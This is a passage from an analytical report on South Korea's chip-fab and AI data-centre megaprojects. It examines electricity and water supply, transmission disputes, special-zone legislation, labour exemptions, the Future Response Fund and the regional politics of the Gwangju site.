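| Small modular reactors | No Korean example yet | 0.7 GW in 2035–36 |
| Large reactors | 14 years planned, nearly 17 in practice | 2.8 GW in 2037–38, perhaps four more later |

The figures for large reactors come from the weekly magazine Hankyoreh 21, which looked at the six most recent reactors of the standard Korean design. These reactors took an average of at least 16 years and 9 months from their first inclusion in an electricity plan to completion, more than seven years longer than intended. The causes of the delays included forged test certificates for cables, stricter earthquake standards and long licensing reviews. The 11th plan allows 13 years and 11 months for a new reactor. If the government decided in January 2027 to build one, it would be finished in December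 2040 on that schedule.

Kim Sung-hwan thinks a reactor could be completed within seven years of securing a site. That would be much faster than Shin Hanul 1, which opened in 2022 after about ten years of construction alone. Even on that schedule, a reactor ordered in 2027 would be too late for the first Gwangju fabs and probably for the second pair.

Some new nuclear power will come sooner because earlier governments ordered it. The operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, hopes to complete the Saeul 3 reactor in the first half of 2027 and Saeul 4 a year later, adding 2.8 gigawatts in the southeast. It has chosen Yeongdeok, on the east coast, for the two large reactors in the 11th plan, and Gijang in Busan for the small modular reactor, according to Industrial Info Resources' *South Korea Picks Sites for New Nuclear Power Projects*. A small modular reactor is built largely from factory-made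 parts, which should shorten construction. The one planned for Gijang would supply 0.7 gigawatts, less than half of what one Gwangju fab needs.

Hanbit is also running out of room for spent fuel. Its storage pools were more than 85 percent full in March and will fill up around 2030 at the present rate, Nam reports. The operator began designing another storage facility in 2023, but local opposition has delayed it. Two more reactors would need even more storage. If the pools filled up before there was somewhere else to put the fuel, the operator would have to shut down reactors that the southwest is counting on.

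### Renewables, storage and gas

The government wants 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030. The 11th plan had aimed for 78 gigawatts by then, which required adding an average of 7 gigawatts a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Finalizes 11th Basic Electricity Plan*. Those figures imply a starting point of about 36 gigawatts, so the new target requires adding nearly 11 gigawatts a year over the same period. The government plans to build solar farms on reclaimed land and in border regions, install rooftop panels and speed up offshore wind development, according to Jung's *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy* (2026).

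Park expects those 100 gigawatts to generate about 150 terawatt-hours a year, against 260 for the new fabs and data centres. The real gap is wider, because the 150 includes what today's panels and turbines already produce for other customers. Storage can't close it, since batteries and pumped-storage plants only move energy from one hour to another. (A pumped-storage plant pumps water uphill when power is plentiful and runs it back through turbines later.)

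The ministry and the planning committee also want to end coal-fired generation by 2040, according to Enerdata's *South Korea details plans to phase out coal-fired power by 2040* (2026). Coal produced about 165 terawatt-hours in 2024. Replacing it and meeting the needs of fabs and data centres would take about 425 terawatt-hours by around 2040, more than two-thirds of what the country generates now.

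Gas is the easiest way to cover any shortfall in electricity. Utilities can build a gas plant in a few years, place it near the customer and run it at night, though buyers around the world are waiting for turbines. Using gas to supply 100 terawatt-hours of the new demand would emit about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 6 percent of South Korea's present emissions. It would also make chip prices depend more on the price of imported fuel.

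Yongin already depends on gas, and the August agreement includes three gas plants for Samsung's complex. Under an earlier plan, described in Asia Business Daily's *Six LNG Power Plants in Yongin Semiconductor Complex*, gas would supply 3 gigawatts by 2036 and distant plants would supply more than 7 gigawatts after 2037. Samsung now wants its fabs years earlier, so either the transmission lines from those distant plants must also be ready earlier or gas must supply more power for longer.

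### Lines, towers and KEPCO's debt

Kim Sung-hwan told the August forum that "semiconductor chips or AI data centres" can be ready in two or three years if people put their minds to it, but that power takes much longer. Transmission lines are a large part of the reason. The 11th plan relies on 54 transmission projects, and 30 will probably be late, according to figures presented at the forum. Solar and wind power are concentrated in Honam and on the island of Jeju, while much of the new demand is at Yongin.

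The best energy argument for the southwestern site is that fabs in Gwangju would be closer to power plants. Asia Business Daily's *3GW Power Supply to Honam Semiconductor Complex Starting in 2029* reports that even this site will need additional lines and substations for its second 3 gigawatts. KEPCO has less time to build these than the 2040 dates suggest, because the second pair of fabs could open in the mid-2030s.

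For Yongin, the government wants to make full use of existing lines and put new ones underground where necessary. Underground cable avoids most disputes about towers, but it costs several times as much as an overhead line. It also works poorly over long distances with alternating current, the kind the grid uses, because charging the cable takes up more of its capacity as it gets longer. For long routes, engineers convert the power to direct current and back again, which requires a large converter station at each end. Underground cable is therefore most useful for the last stretch into Yongin, and people living along the rest of the route will still have towers nearby.

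Local opposition can delay a line by many years. In 2001 KEPCO chose Miryang, in the southeast, for a line from a nuclear plant. Residents began demanding its cancellation in 2005 over property values, noise and possible effects on health. Two of them died by suicide during the dispute, and more than 20 people were injured in 2014 when the authorities broke up a sit-in. A committee from Miryang and neighbouring Cheongdo now accuses the government of repeating this for Yongin, with 3,800 kilometres of high-voltage lines that burden the places they cross for the benefit of factories near Seoul. The comparison is fair with respect to who is burdened and who benefits. KEPCO can reduce the conflict by paying residents more and consulting them before it fixes the route, but consultation takes time that the new schedules do not allow.

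KEPCO also has to pay for the new transmission lines. It sold electricity below cost after fuel prices rose in 2021, lost more than 40 trillion won in three years and ended 2024 with debts of about 205 trillion won. Even before the June announcement, its transmission programme to 2038 was expected to cost about 73 trillion won. KEPCO is profitable again, but the surest way to pay for more lines would be to raise electricity prices, which would increase costs for the factories the plan is supposed to help.

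The August agreement deals with part of this by having Samsung and SK Hynix share the cost of their supply lines. On the day of the August forum, the National Assembly amended three laws to let private companies help build the national grid. Park Tae-woong, who chairs a policy group called the Green Paper Forum, suggested taking grid investment away from KEPCO altogether. Private money would help with the debt but would do little about objections from residents, who care more about where the towers stand than who owns them.

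Enerdata's *South Korea unveils USD747bn energy transition and decarbonisation plan to 2035* (2026) reports a much larger sum, 1,000 trillion won over ten years, but this covers decarbonisation and growth across the economy, not just the grid.

### Water in a region with droughts

Fabs in the southwest and Yongin together need 2.15 million tonnes of water a day, which iNews24 says is more than all the tap water used in Honam. The southwest's share, 650,000 tonnes, would meet the household needs of more than two million people, compared with Gwangju's population of about 1.4 million.

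Kim Sung-hwan responded to worries about water shortages on Facebook three days before the June briefing. *Minister pushes back on water shortage fears for Gwangju-South Jeolla semiconductor complex* (Jang, 2026) reports that he said the Yeongsan and Seomjin river basins can store about 1.5 billion tonnes of water. The fabs would use about 237 million tonnes a year, or 16 percent of that. *Top ministers pledge full support for Honam semiconductor cluster* (Bae, 2026) reports that Kim later said the government could secure up to 1 million tonnes a day, about 50 percent more than the fabs need.

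This should be enough in a normal year, but 1.5 billion tonnes is how much the reservoirs can hold, and in a drought they hold far less. In 2022 and 2023, during the region's longest drought on record, Gwangju's main source of drinking water, the Dongbok reservoir, fell below 20 percent of its capacity. The city asked residents to save water and began drawing from the Yeongsan river. Some islands rationed water for months. Petrochemical plants at Yeosu, on the south coast, rescheduled maintenance to use less water.

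Dongbok reservoir holds around 90 million tonnes when full, and the fabs alone would empty it in less than five months. If every reservoir in the two basins fell to 20 percent, they would hold 300 million tonnes, little more than the fabs would use in a year. Households and farms would need that water too. The fabs could hardly stop production to save water, so other users would have to cut their use by more.

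The government therefore wants to supplement the multipurpose dams with other sources. Treated sewage is probably the best of these because cities produce it even in a drought. In 2022, Samsung and the government agreed on a similar scheme for the fabs south of Seoul. Fabs can also clean and reuse much of their own wastewater, so they take less from the rivers. But reuse means less treated water flows back into the Yeongsan, where farmers downstream use it in dry summers.

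The climate ministry is also considering mobile desalination plants and groundwater dams, which are underground walls that hold back water in sand and gravel. Experts cited in *South Korea's Gwangju chip hub faces looming water crunch* (Chiang, 2026) favour underground storage, which loses little to evaporation. Desalination would work in any drought. It uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so making all 650,000 tonnes a day from seawater would take less than 100 megawatts, a small addition to 6.3 gigawatts. But mobile plants are small and Gwangju is inland, so desalination on that scale would require permanent coastal plants and a long pipeline.

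When the water arrives also depends on pipelines. At Yongin, a new pipeline from the Han river system was originally scheduled to start deliveries in 2031, but Samsung now hopes to open its first fab there in 2029. The government has promised to finish the water projects early, and in Gwangju it wants initial supplies by the end of 2028. A contract for the pipeline in 2027 would be better evidence that the water will arrive on time than another estimate of dam capacity.

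The data centres need water too, though no official has given a total. The first phase would use nearly 300,000 tonnes a day at 80 percent load if its cooling towers evaporated 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common figure in the United States. Sealed liquid cooling with dry radiators uses far less water but more electricity, especially in summer. The companies' choice could greatly affect nearby towns.

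### Grid access and prices for data centres

Kim Sung-hwan's June package has three measures for data centres. The government will publish how much capacity is free at 345-kilovolt substations, speed up grid assessments for sites outside the Seoul area, and introduce a special electricity tariff for AI data centres.

Publishing the spare capacity may be the most useful of these measures. Until now, a developer could buy land, apply for a connection and only then learn that the substation was full. A public list will let SK and its competitors start with places that have power, and will make it harder for local governments to promise power they do not have. Assessments already appear to be getting faster, since GS received the one for Donghae within three months.

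Donghae is also a sensible location because power stations on the east coast produce more electricity than the lines to Seoul can carry, and a data centre beside them can use the surplus. A GS subsidiary has run a coal-fired station of about 1.2 gigawatts in the city since 2017. The station could help supply the data centre in its early years, but the government wants to end coal power by 2040, and American tenants with climate targets may not accept it even now.

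The government has not said how low the special tariff will be. Large industrial customers pay about 180 won per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a gigawatt data centre running at 80 percent load would have an electricity bill of about 1.3 trillion won a year, while its processors and other equipment would lose about 10 trillion won in value. A 10 percent discount on electricity would cut the owner's costs by about 1 percent. That is unlikely to change a decision by Amazon or OpenAI, for whom getting connected to the grid a year earlier would be worth much more.

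The same discount would cost KEPCO about 590 billion won a year for every 10 won off the price once the first phase was running. If the tariff is below the cost of supply, other customers or KEPCO's creditors will pay the difference. The tariff could instead charge data centres for the new lines they require, or give them cheaper power at midday, when solar output is high. The climate ministry plans a wider reform of electricity prices and a separate regulator, which would be a good opportunity to decide the tariff publicly.

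### Critics, the ministry and the 12th plan

Kim Byung-kwon of the Green Transition Institute called the first phase "a sudden plan made without consideration for power and water usage". According to 비즈한국, he pointed out that the draft 12th electricity plan, as discussed up to May, did not include this phase. Other critics quoted in the article expect fossil-fuel plants to run more, because nuclear plants take over ten years to build and the data centres only about three.

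The first objection was correct in June, because the April draft had 4 gigawatts for data centres and the government then announced 18.4. The August forecast has since added the new projects to expected demand. The official demand total is now roughly complete, but there is still no list of power plants to meet it. In South Korea, industrial sites have usually come first and the grid afterwards. Park expects future projects to be planned around the available power instead.

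The ministry has made conflicting statements about gas. In June it promised data centres a mix of renewable, nuclear and fossil power. In August it presented the president with a strategy for an "electrostate" that would run AI on clean energy. Later that month, iNews24 reported that the ministry intended to expand gas generation and keep coal as a "security" source, and the proposal to phase out coal by 2040 followed in September. These positions can be reconciled if coal plants stay on standby and gas fills the gap until there is enough wind and nuclear power. In that case, the critics are right about the 2030s, and the ministry hopes to supply clean power later.

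Lee Heon-seok of Energy Justice Actions, a campaign group, wants the government to require renewable power and residents' consent for new data centres. He cites Germany, which is raising its requirement to 100 percent renewable electricity from 2027. A rule that strict would slow the first phase considerably. Requiring owners to pay for new renewable capacity as they expand would be milder. It would address most of the objection and still allow the first halls to open.

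As of early December, the 12th plan has no final text, although iNews24 had expected the government's version in October. The argument over nuclear power is delaying it. A commission on the issue is due to convene a panel of 300 citizens from 11 to 13 December. Segye Ilbo reported in October that the panel would choose upper and lower limits for nuclear power's share of generation rather than vote for or against expansion.

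On 23 November the commission's three experts in favour of expansion suspended their participation because the commission would not ask citizens what the nuclear share should be in 2050. Two days later, a briefing by neutral experts replaced a planned public debate. They presented both sides but, according to Segye Ilbo, could not answer citizens' questions clearly.

One of the three, Chung Bum-jin of Kyung Hee University, told Hankyoreh 21 that the 11th plan already fixes supply until 2038, so a discussion that stops at 2040 would decide only two years. He would rather settle the best electricity mix for 2050 and work back from there. The experts who want less nuclear power reply that there is no official demand forecast for 2050, and Chung accepts that this makes precise figures unreasonable. Reactors ordered now are unlikely to run before 2040, so the mix for that year has little to do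 with them, but a percentage for 2050 would be mostly guesswork. The commission has offered to ask only whether nuclear power should grow, shrink or stay the same in the long term, but the opponents of expansion reject even that.

This affects the later fabs at Yongin and SK's second phase, but not the first 3 gigawatts for Gwangju. For those later projects, the government has to choose between more gas, much faster growth in renewables and a later start. The key figure in the final plan will be the gas capacity for 2035, five years before any newly approved reactor could realistically open.

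## Laws, permits and public money

Before companies can spend most of what they have promised, the state has to decide on the electricity plan, designate land, grant permits, review environmental effects, set taxes, and pay for the roads and pipelines that several companies share. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly approved the public money for 2027. A week earlier it had not begun to examine the special law that the government had promised to pass by the end of the year.

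### Ten years of steps in five

A chip complex traditionally goes through approval, land purchase and site design one after another. 김 (2026) reports in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* that this takes more than ten years and that the government wants to cut it to under five by carrying out the steps at the same time.

If approval takes four years, and buying the land and designing the site take three years each, doing them one after another takes ten years. Starting all three together takes four, which leaves a fifth year for whatever has to wait until the end, without making any single step faster. Some work is wasted, because engineers are designing for boundaries that may still change, and LH is negotiating with owners it cannot yet force to sell.

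Gwangju should gain less from permit reform than an ordinary site would. The state already owns most of the air base, and the Korea Land and Housing Corporation (LH) started on the design in October without waiting for approval. The slowest step is moving the aircraft, which permit reform cannot speed up.

Other measures shorten or remove the checks themselves. In an environmental impact assessment, the developer surveys wildlife, air, water and noise and predicts what the project will change, and officials can demand a different design. The Mega Special Zone bill would shorten this process. That does little harm if officials just answer faster, but a useful survey of the Yeongsan river has to include a dry season, so the survey would be inadequate if the legal deadline fell before one.

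In August the government announced plans to exempt the Gwangju complex from a preliminary feasibility study, in which economists compare the public cost of a large project with its benefits. Regional projects often do badly in these studies because fewer people use them, so a strict test would repeatedly favour Seoul. But without the study, taxpayers lose an independent estimate of what the complex will cost them. In late November, *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다* (정, 2026) still listed feasibility studies among the obstacles to public infrastructure, along with permits that take 42 months, so the waiver may not cover every road and pipeline that serves the site.

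For data centres outside the capital region, the government is considering a partial exemption from the grid impact assessment where power is plentiful. It would also ignore unstaffed server and cooling rooms when calculating how many parking spaces a building needs. The grid assessment is harder to give up than the parking rule, because it checks whether the local lines can carry the load.

### The Mega Special Zone bill

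The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026) describes a bill that would set up a framework for special zones to attract high-tech investment outside the capital region. Local governments and companies could choose from about 320 exemptions. Some are open to every industry, such as higher limits on how much of a plot a factory may cover, or a single approval that counts as several permits. A company could also ask to have a rule not on the list temporarily suspended. Large investments would qualify for a new subsidy.

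The count of 320 exemptions is a poor measure of how much easier building will become. Sohn Dong-kyun, who is responsible for regulation at the Office for Government Policy Coordination, said most of the exemptions were new but that nobody had counted the ones that already apply in other special zones. He described the list as everything the ministries could give.

To create a zone, local governments and companies would submit a plan. The Regulatory Rationalisation Committee, which met under the president in October, would review the exemptions, and another committee would review the whole plan. The prime minister would then approve it, and the industry minister would designate the zone. The government wants at least one zone in each region by mid-2027 and is already drafting the detailed rules.

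The Assembly is far behind that schedule. A member of the ruling Democratic Party introduced the first version of the bill on 20 October, 113 days after the June briefing, and four more followed. On 5 November the Assembly created an 18-member special committee to examine them together. The opposition People Power Party, which is entitled to six seats, wants the ordinary committees to handle the bills and had named no members. On 26 November the Assembly's records listed all five bills as "received", the stage before they go to a committee.

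The regular session ends on 9 December, so enacting the bill in 2026 would require an extra session and unusual speed. The Democrats have the votes to pass it alone, and the Speaker can assign opposition members to a committee without their party's consent, as a Speaker did in 2020. Passage in early 2027 seems more likely than failure. But each zone would then have to go through two committees as well as the prime minister and the industry minister, which makes mid-2027 a tight target.

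### The argument over working hours

Three proposed labour exemptions caused much of the early delay. South Korea limits the working week to 52 hours, including overtime. The first exemption would lift this limit for the top 3 percent of research staff, presumably ranked by pay. The second would let companies average flexible hours over six months instead of three, so that employees could work longer in a busy period and less afterwards. The third would let companies keep workers on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two.

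The industry and labour ministries disagreed in August over exemptions from the 52-hour week (이, 2026, *‘주52시간 특례’ 메가특구법에 넣나… 산업·노동부 신경전*). The Democrats eventually introduced two versions of the bill, one with the exemptions and one without, and plan to merge them after talks between unions, employers and the government. Six business associations called the version without exemptions "very regrettable" and promised fair pay and health protection for the researchers affected (박, 2026, *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"*). The two main union federations want the exemptions withdrawn, iNews24 reports.

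The same dispute delayed the Special Act on Semiconductors, which the Assembly eventually passed without an exemption from the 52-hour weekly limit. Leaving out the exemption would probably be the quickest solution here too. Letting a small group of researchers work longer hours has little to do with preparing land in Gwangju, though four-year contracts could affect many more people.

Opposition goes beyond the unions. In November, seven political parties and 83 civic groups demanded that the Democrats withdraw the bill. They argued that it favours large companies and does nothing to protect residents, according to Pressian. A requirement to publish the environmental data and compensate people along new power lines would address part of their criticism without adding years of delay.

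A late act would delay the subsidy and the shorter environmental assessment, but it would not stop the Gwangju complex, because LH can apply for approval under the existing law on industrial sites. If LH is counting on the shorter assessment to get approval in mid-2027, ground works could also start later.

### What the other laws allow

The Special Act on Semiconductors took effect in August 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Mega Special Zone Special Act to Be Enacted Within the Year*, it lets the industry minister designate national chip clusters, draw up plans for them and arrange support from other ministries. In July, Kim Jung-kwan promised to revise it within the year. He wanted to turn a broad framework into "a powerful implementation-oriented special law", according to Financial News. This would presumably give ministries duties and deadlines as well as powers.

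Data centres have their own act, which The Asia Business Daily described as already being enforced in June. In October the government said it would use the act to combine scattered permits into one procedure with a time-out rule, which normally means a permit counts as granted if the agency misses its deadline. Developers probably cannot rely on all of these changes yet, since they were still plans in October.

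| Measure | Content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mega Special Zone bill | About 320 exemptions, subsidy, tax relief | Five versions; review not begun on 26 November |
| Special Act on Semiconductors | Chip clusters and support for them | In force since August |
| Revision of that act | Stronger powers to carry out large projects | Promised for 2026; no reported vote |
| AI Data Centre Special Act | Combined permits with deadlines | Enforcement under way; some rules still planned in October |
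| Industrial Sites Act amendment | Approval, land purchase and design at the same time | Introduced in July |
| Feasibility-study waiver | No cost-benefit study for the Gwangju complex | Announced in August |
| Jeonbuk Special Act amendment | 31 exemptions, including data centres and robots | Passed committee on 2 December; final vote to come |
| Production tax credit | Lower taxes for makers of seven products, including chips | Proposed by 9 November |
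| Future Response Fund Act | Fund for extra tax revenue | Passed on 2 December |

The Jeonbuk amendment is mainly for Hyundai's projects at Saemangeum. iNews24 reports that it would let companies in designated investment zones buy or rent public land without a tender, and that operators in a data-centre cluster could get help with their early running costs. A lawmaker introduced the amendment in April, before the Three Mega Projects existed, which may be why it is further along than the main bill.

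Ministries can make many smaller changes without the Assembly's approval. One plan would treat a whole chip complex as a single bonded zone, where companies can hold imported goods before paying duty, so each factory would no longer have to renew its own licence every five to ten years. Another, due in January 2027, would let fabs store gases together if they do not react with each other. These changes would remove routine work at little risk to the public.

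### Direct spending and tax credits

The most visible pledge of public money is more than 30 trillion won for chip research over 15 years. That averages about 2 trillion won a year, and the total is less than Samsung spent on research in 2024. The money could matter a good deal to universities and small chip designers, but it will hardly change what Samsung and SK Hynix do.

The government's September proposal for the 2027 budget also set aside 2.6 trillion won for a special chip account, 2.6 trillion for trials of physical AI, and 4.7 trillion for Korean AI models, including 10,000 graphics processors, data and training (김 (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*). These total 9.9 trillion won, or 1.2 percent of the proposed budget. The trials give robot makers some of the early demand they have asked for.

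Suppliers have been promised two funds, each described as worth 5 trillion won, but the funds work very differently. The chip fund is to invest money from large companies, the industry ministry's growth fund and financial investors. The trade finance fund, which is for exporters, would receive contributions of at least 250 billion won. Money Today reports that it would lend or guarantee 20 times that amount, which is how the government arrives at 5 trillion. A separate research programme for suppliers is worth 1 trillion won over ten years.

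Tax credits could be worth far more than any of this. Since 2025, large chipmakers have been able to deduct 20 percent of their spending on qualifying equipment from their tax bills. If three-quarters of the 800 trillion won for the southwest went to such equipment, the deductions would total about 120 trillion won, four times the research programme. A minimum tax limits how much of the credit a company can use in one year, and the credit would have to last until the mid-2030s to reach that total. It is still probably the state's largest contribution, although the plan's totals don't include it.

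The production credit in the table would add to this. It is for companies that "produce and sell" the seven products in Korea. If the products must also be sold in Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix would gain little, because they export most of their chips.

### The Future Response Fund

In July the presidential chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced a Future Response Fund for the extra tax revenue from the chip boom, saying the country should not "squander" the money. Many politicians had expected another supplementary budget. Connor (2026), in *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*, reports that the fund was to support the Three Mega Projects and help people in their twenties and thirties with housing, jobs and new businesses.

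The fund receives tax revenue above the trend of the past ten years. For example, if the trend pointed to 400 trillion won and the state collected 550 trillion, 150 trillion would go into the fund. The government expects 2027 revenue to exceed the trend by 158.5 trillion won. Part of this year's unexpected revenue and some smaller items will bring the fund's starting balance to 201.5 trillion won, according to 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*.

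Only 39 trillion won of this is for projects in 2027. The account for growth industries gets 13.7 trillion, regional projects 9.8 trillion, education and training 9.0 trillion, and young people 6.4 trillion. Another 129.2 trillion stays in reserve. Much of the rest presumably replaces government bonds, since the parties agreed to use the fund to cut bond issues by 17.5 trillion won. The growth account is about 7 percent of the fund and covers other industries as well as the Three Mega Projects.

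The opposition argued that the fund would weaken the Assembly's control of spending and that the government should repay debt first. It also defended local governments, which receive a share of national tax revenue and stood to lose some of it to the fund, even though the plan was meant to strengthen the regions.

The compromise gives local governments 15.8 trillion won, allows the fund to repay government bonds, and lowers the limit on how far ministers can change the fund's main spending items without a vote, from 30 percent to 20 percent (라 (2026), in *與野, 2년 연속 예산안 법정시한 내 '극적 합의'*). The Assembly passed the 825 trillion won budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The small Rebuilding Korea Party complained that the leaders of the two largest parties had settled it behind closed doors (조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*).

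Several economists still criticize the fund. In *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*, 박 (2026) quotes Hwang Seong-hyeon of Incheon National University, who objects that the state is borrowing more to build up savings. Kim Woo-cheol of the University of Seoul adds that using the fund to buy back bonds would mean repaying debt with borrowed money. Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University fears that the government will put taxes into risky assets. Supporters reply that the country needs money to change its economy and that the Assembly now has more control.

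If the government used the whole reserve to repay debt, next year's debt would fall from 48 percent of GDP to about 44 percent, and the government could borrow again in a downturn. Keeping the money makes financial sense only if the fund earns at least as much as the state pays in interest. Each percentage point of difference is worth about 1.3 trillion won a year. The better argument for the fund is political, because a government facing a recession may find it easier to spend savings on a half-built pipeline than to defend new borrowing.

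### Who should benefit from the boom

The fund is also part of a wider argument about who should benefit from chip profits. Lee said in August that the benefits of an achievement the whole community made possible should not go only to "certain companies or regions". The fund redirects ordinary tax revenue, which is high because Samsung, SK Hynix and their employees are earning so much. It does not impose a special levy on either company.

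Employees also have a strong claim on the profits. In 2025 SK Hynix agreed with its union to pay 10 percent of its operating profit in bonuses. For the third quarter alone, that is 8.3 trillion won, more than the entire chip fund for suppliers. Shareholders are to receive about 100 trillion won for 2026. Suppliers have negotiated much less, although the new fabs cannot run without them. The government could help suppliers more by pressing the chipmakers to pay them better prices than by adding another loan scheme.

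### Who is in charge

President Lee chairs the review meetings. The first, on 6 July, covered Yongin and the choice of the air base. At the second, on 10 August, he told officials to take all administrative steps at once and move "with the speed of lightning", according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026). That meeting also covered support for suppliers and for projects in the other regions. The third, on 29 September, was about living conditions around the sites. The Korea Herald's *Lee to preside over meeting on 3 megaprojects* (2026) lists the ministries of land, education, culture and health among those due to report, with Samsung and SK executives attending.

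Below the president, it is less clear who is responsible. Kang Hoon-sik announced the site and the fund, while Kim Yong-beom makes the economic case. The president's economic secretary follows up the decisions with the industry ministry, whose minister reports to the cabinet. Chungcheong, the southeast and the ruling party each have their own task force. In August the government also promised a council of ministries and a dedicated organisation for the programme.

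Direct access to the president helps when two ministries disagree, as they did over the air base, but it helps less with routine work because a president cannot follow up on every late permit. A published list of deadlines, with one official responsible for each, would make delays easier to spot and help the programme survive a change of government in 2030.

### Trade complaints and court cases

World Trade Organization rules allow a country to put an extra duty on imports if a subsidy for particular companies, industries or regions harms its own producers. The subsidy in the Mega Special Zone bill would be easy to challenge because it is tied to designated regions. The rules also ban subsidies that depend on exports, so the trade finance fund has to charge enough to cover its long-term costs.

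In 2003 the United States imposed a duty of about 44 percent on DRAM from Hynix, now SK Hynix, after concluding that the Korean government had directed banks to rescue the company. Washington's current complaint about Gwangju and excess capacity could therefore lead to another duty. While memory is scarce, American buyers have reason to oppose a duty because it would raise their costs. They would have less reason in a glut, when Micron would also be asking for protection.

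Shorter environmental reviews carry legal as well as ecological risks. In 2025 a Seoul court cancelled the plan for an airport at Saemangeum, partly because the government had not properly assessed the danger of birds striking aircraft. The Asia Business Daily still described the project as stalled in June 2026. If a court found a similar fault at Gwangju after construction had begun, the companies could lose more time than the shorter review had saved, and the delay would cost much more than fixing the survey in 2027.

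### When the extra revenue stops

The National Assembly Budget Office expects tax revenue to exceed its ten-year trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 and 2030, 임 reports. This could happen without a collapse in chip prices. If officials recalculate the trend each year, the boom years will raise it, and the same level of revenue may no longer exceed it.

If project spending stayed at next year's rate, the reserve would last a little more than three years without new money. If revenue in 2028 covered that year's projects, the reserve could pay for later projects into early 2032. But the Assembly has already used the fund for other parts of the 2027 budget, and the parties will be tempted to do so again. Child care and allowances for veterans, which the Assembly increased this year, are recurring expenses and politically very hard to cut.

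A fall in memory prices would reduce tax revenue just as Samsung and SK Hynix were looking for spending to postpone. The reserve would be useful then, provided the government had not spent it. For Gwangju, the safest public money is whatever ministries commit to signed contracts for land, power and water in 2027 and 2028, while the fund is still growing.

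## Finding the workers and choosing the regions

Seoul and the area around it cover about 12 percent of South Korea's land but have just over half of its people and output. President Lee's policy of balanced development aims to build up large regional economies that can compete with the capital for jobs and young people. In *South Korea bets on southwest semiconductor cluster, but key hurdles remain*, Fan (2026) describes the investment in the southwest as a response to this concentration as well as to demand for AI chips.

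At the September review meeting, Lee assigned Honam to make chips, Chungcheong to package them, and the southeast to supply materials, parts and equipment, iNews24 reports. Chungcheong and the southeast already do much of this work, while Honam has some packaging but no memory fabs. People who know how to make wafers are much harder to move between regions than the wafers themselves. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so one truck could carry a fab's daily output from Gwangju to the packaging plants.

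### The argument over the southwest

Conservative lawmakers say companies should decide where to build, and some warn that government intervention undermines market principles, according to The Korea Times. This objection is based on the idea that a company knows its own costs and pays for its own mistakes. The lawmakers also doubt that the southwest has the engineers and suppliers a chip plant needs. If both points are right, Samsung and SK Hynix would not have chosen Gwangju on their own, so the choice must be political and will delay the industry.

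The government can answer the first point by noting that both companies have endorsed the site. Samsung's chairman cited Gwangju's power, water, workforce and incentives, and the presidential office says both companies called the air base the most suitable candidate. But the companies were dealing with a government that controls their permits, land and power. Samsung's largest union says managers told it in two meetings that executives also found the project a burden (장, 2026, *삼성전자 초기업노조 '메가프로젝트'를 2027년 교섭 안건으로, "호남 반도체에 조합원 84% 반대*). The union opposes the project, so its account alone is weak evidence, but industry officials also said that both companies had preferred Yongin.

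The companies probably accepted Gwangju as the best site they could get. In December 2025, the government had said it would designate new high-tech complexes only outside the capital region. Whether this restriction was a mistake depends on how much more power and water the capital region could have supplied. Yoo Hoi-jun, an electrical engineer at KAIST, also sees a political risk in the capital region. He says that in a power shortage, politicians would side with voters and might shut factories down (Lee, 2026, *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects*). SK Hynix might not have built near Seoul even without the restriction. *Samsung eyes Gwangju chip site* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company was still comparing South Jeolla with sites abroad three days before the announcement.

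The critics are mostly right about engineers and suppliers. Financial News (2026) reports that the industry's core staff work around Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Icheon, and that companies doubt they could relocate many of them. The high-speed train from Seoul to Gwangju takes about two hours, which is too long to wait for a repair engineer when a machine stops, so equipment makers will have to station people in Gwangju. They have much more reason to do that for four fabs than for one, so doubts about whether the later fabs will be built could make the first one harder to run.

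The choice of region looks political, since about 85 percent of voters in Gwangju and South Jeolla chose Lee in 2025. He denies that the projects are a favour to the provinces and calls them the only way for the country to win the "fourth industrial revolution", iNews24 reports. In July he asked critics to call the plan either impossible or unfair to other regions, but not both (Financial News). This is a poor answer, because a plan can be possible, expensive and unfair at the same time. Still, a political motive would not make the site unsuitable.

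The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Accelerate 'Honam Semiconductor Investment'* cites six to eight years from groundbreaking to operation for clusters near Seoul. Gwangju will probably miss its 2030 date. But a late Gwangju fab delays the industry only if the company could have opened the same fab sooner elsewhere, or if Gwangju takes workers away from Yongin. The loss of workers is the more serious risk, because all the new sites need experienced staff in the same few years.

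### 12,000 people or 23,000

In a modern fab, automated vehicles on the ceiling carry most of the wafers, and most of the staff keep the process running. Technicians work in shifts to maintain the machines, process engineers adjust temperatures and gas flows, and other engineers trace defects back to the step that caused them. A separate team runs the power, water and gas systems.

Estimates of the workforce for the four southwestern fabs differ by about a factor of two. Financial News gives about 3,000 workers per fab, or 12,000 in total. *Chonnam National University positions itself as key partner* (Park, 2026) gives more than 23,000 skilled staff, or nearly 6,000 per fab. The higher figure may include contractors and the equipment makers' own engineers, who work in the fabs every day but aren't on the chipmaker's payroll.

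Even the higher estimate of 23,000 jobs is small for an investment of 800 trillion won. It works out to about 35 billion won per job. The lower estimate gives 67 billion, close to the figure for GS's data centre at Donghae. If the fabs transform the southwest, they will do so mainly through suppliers, construction work, local taxes and spending by well-paid staff.

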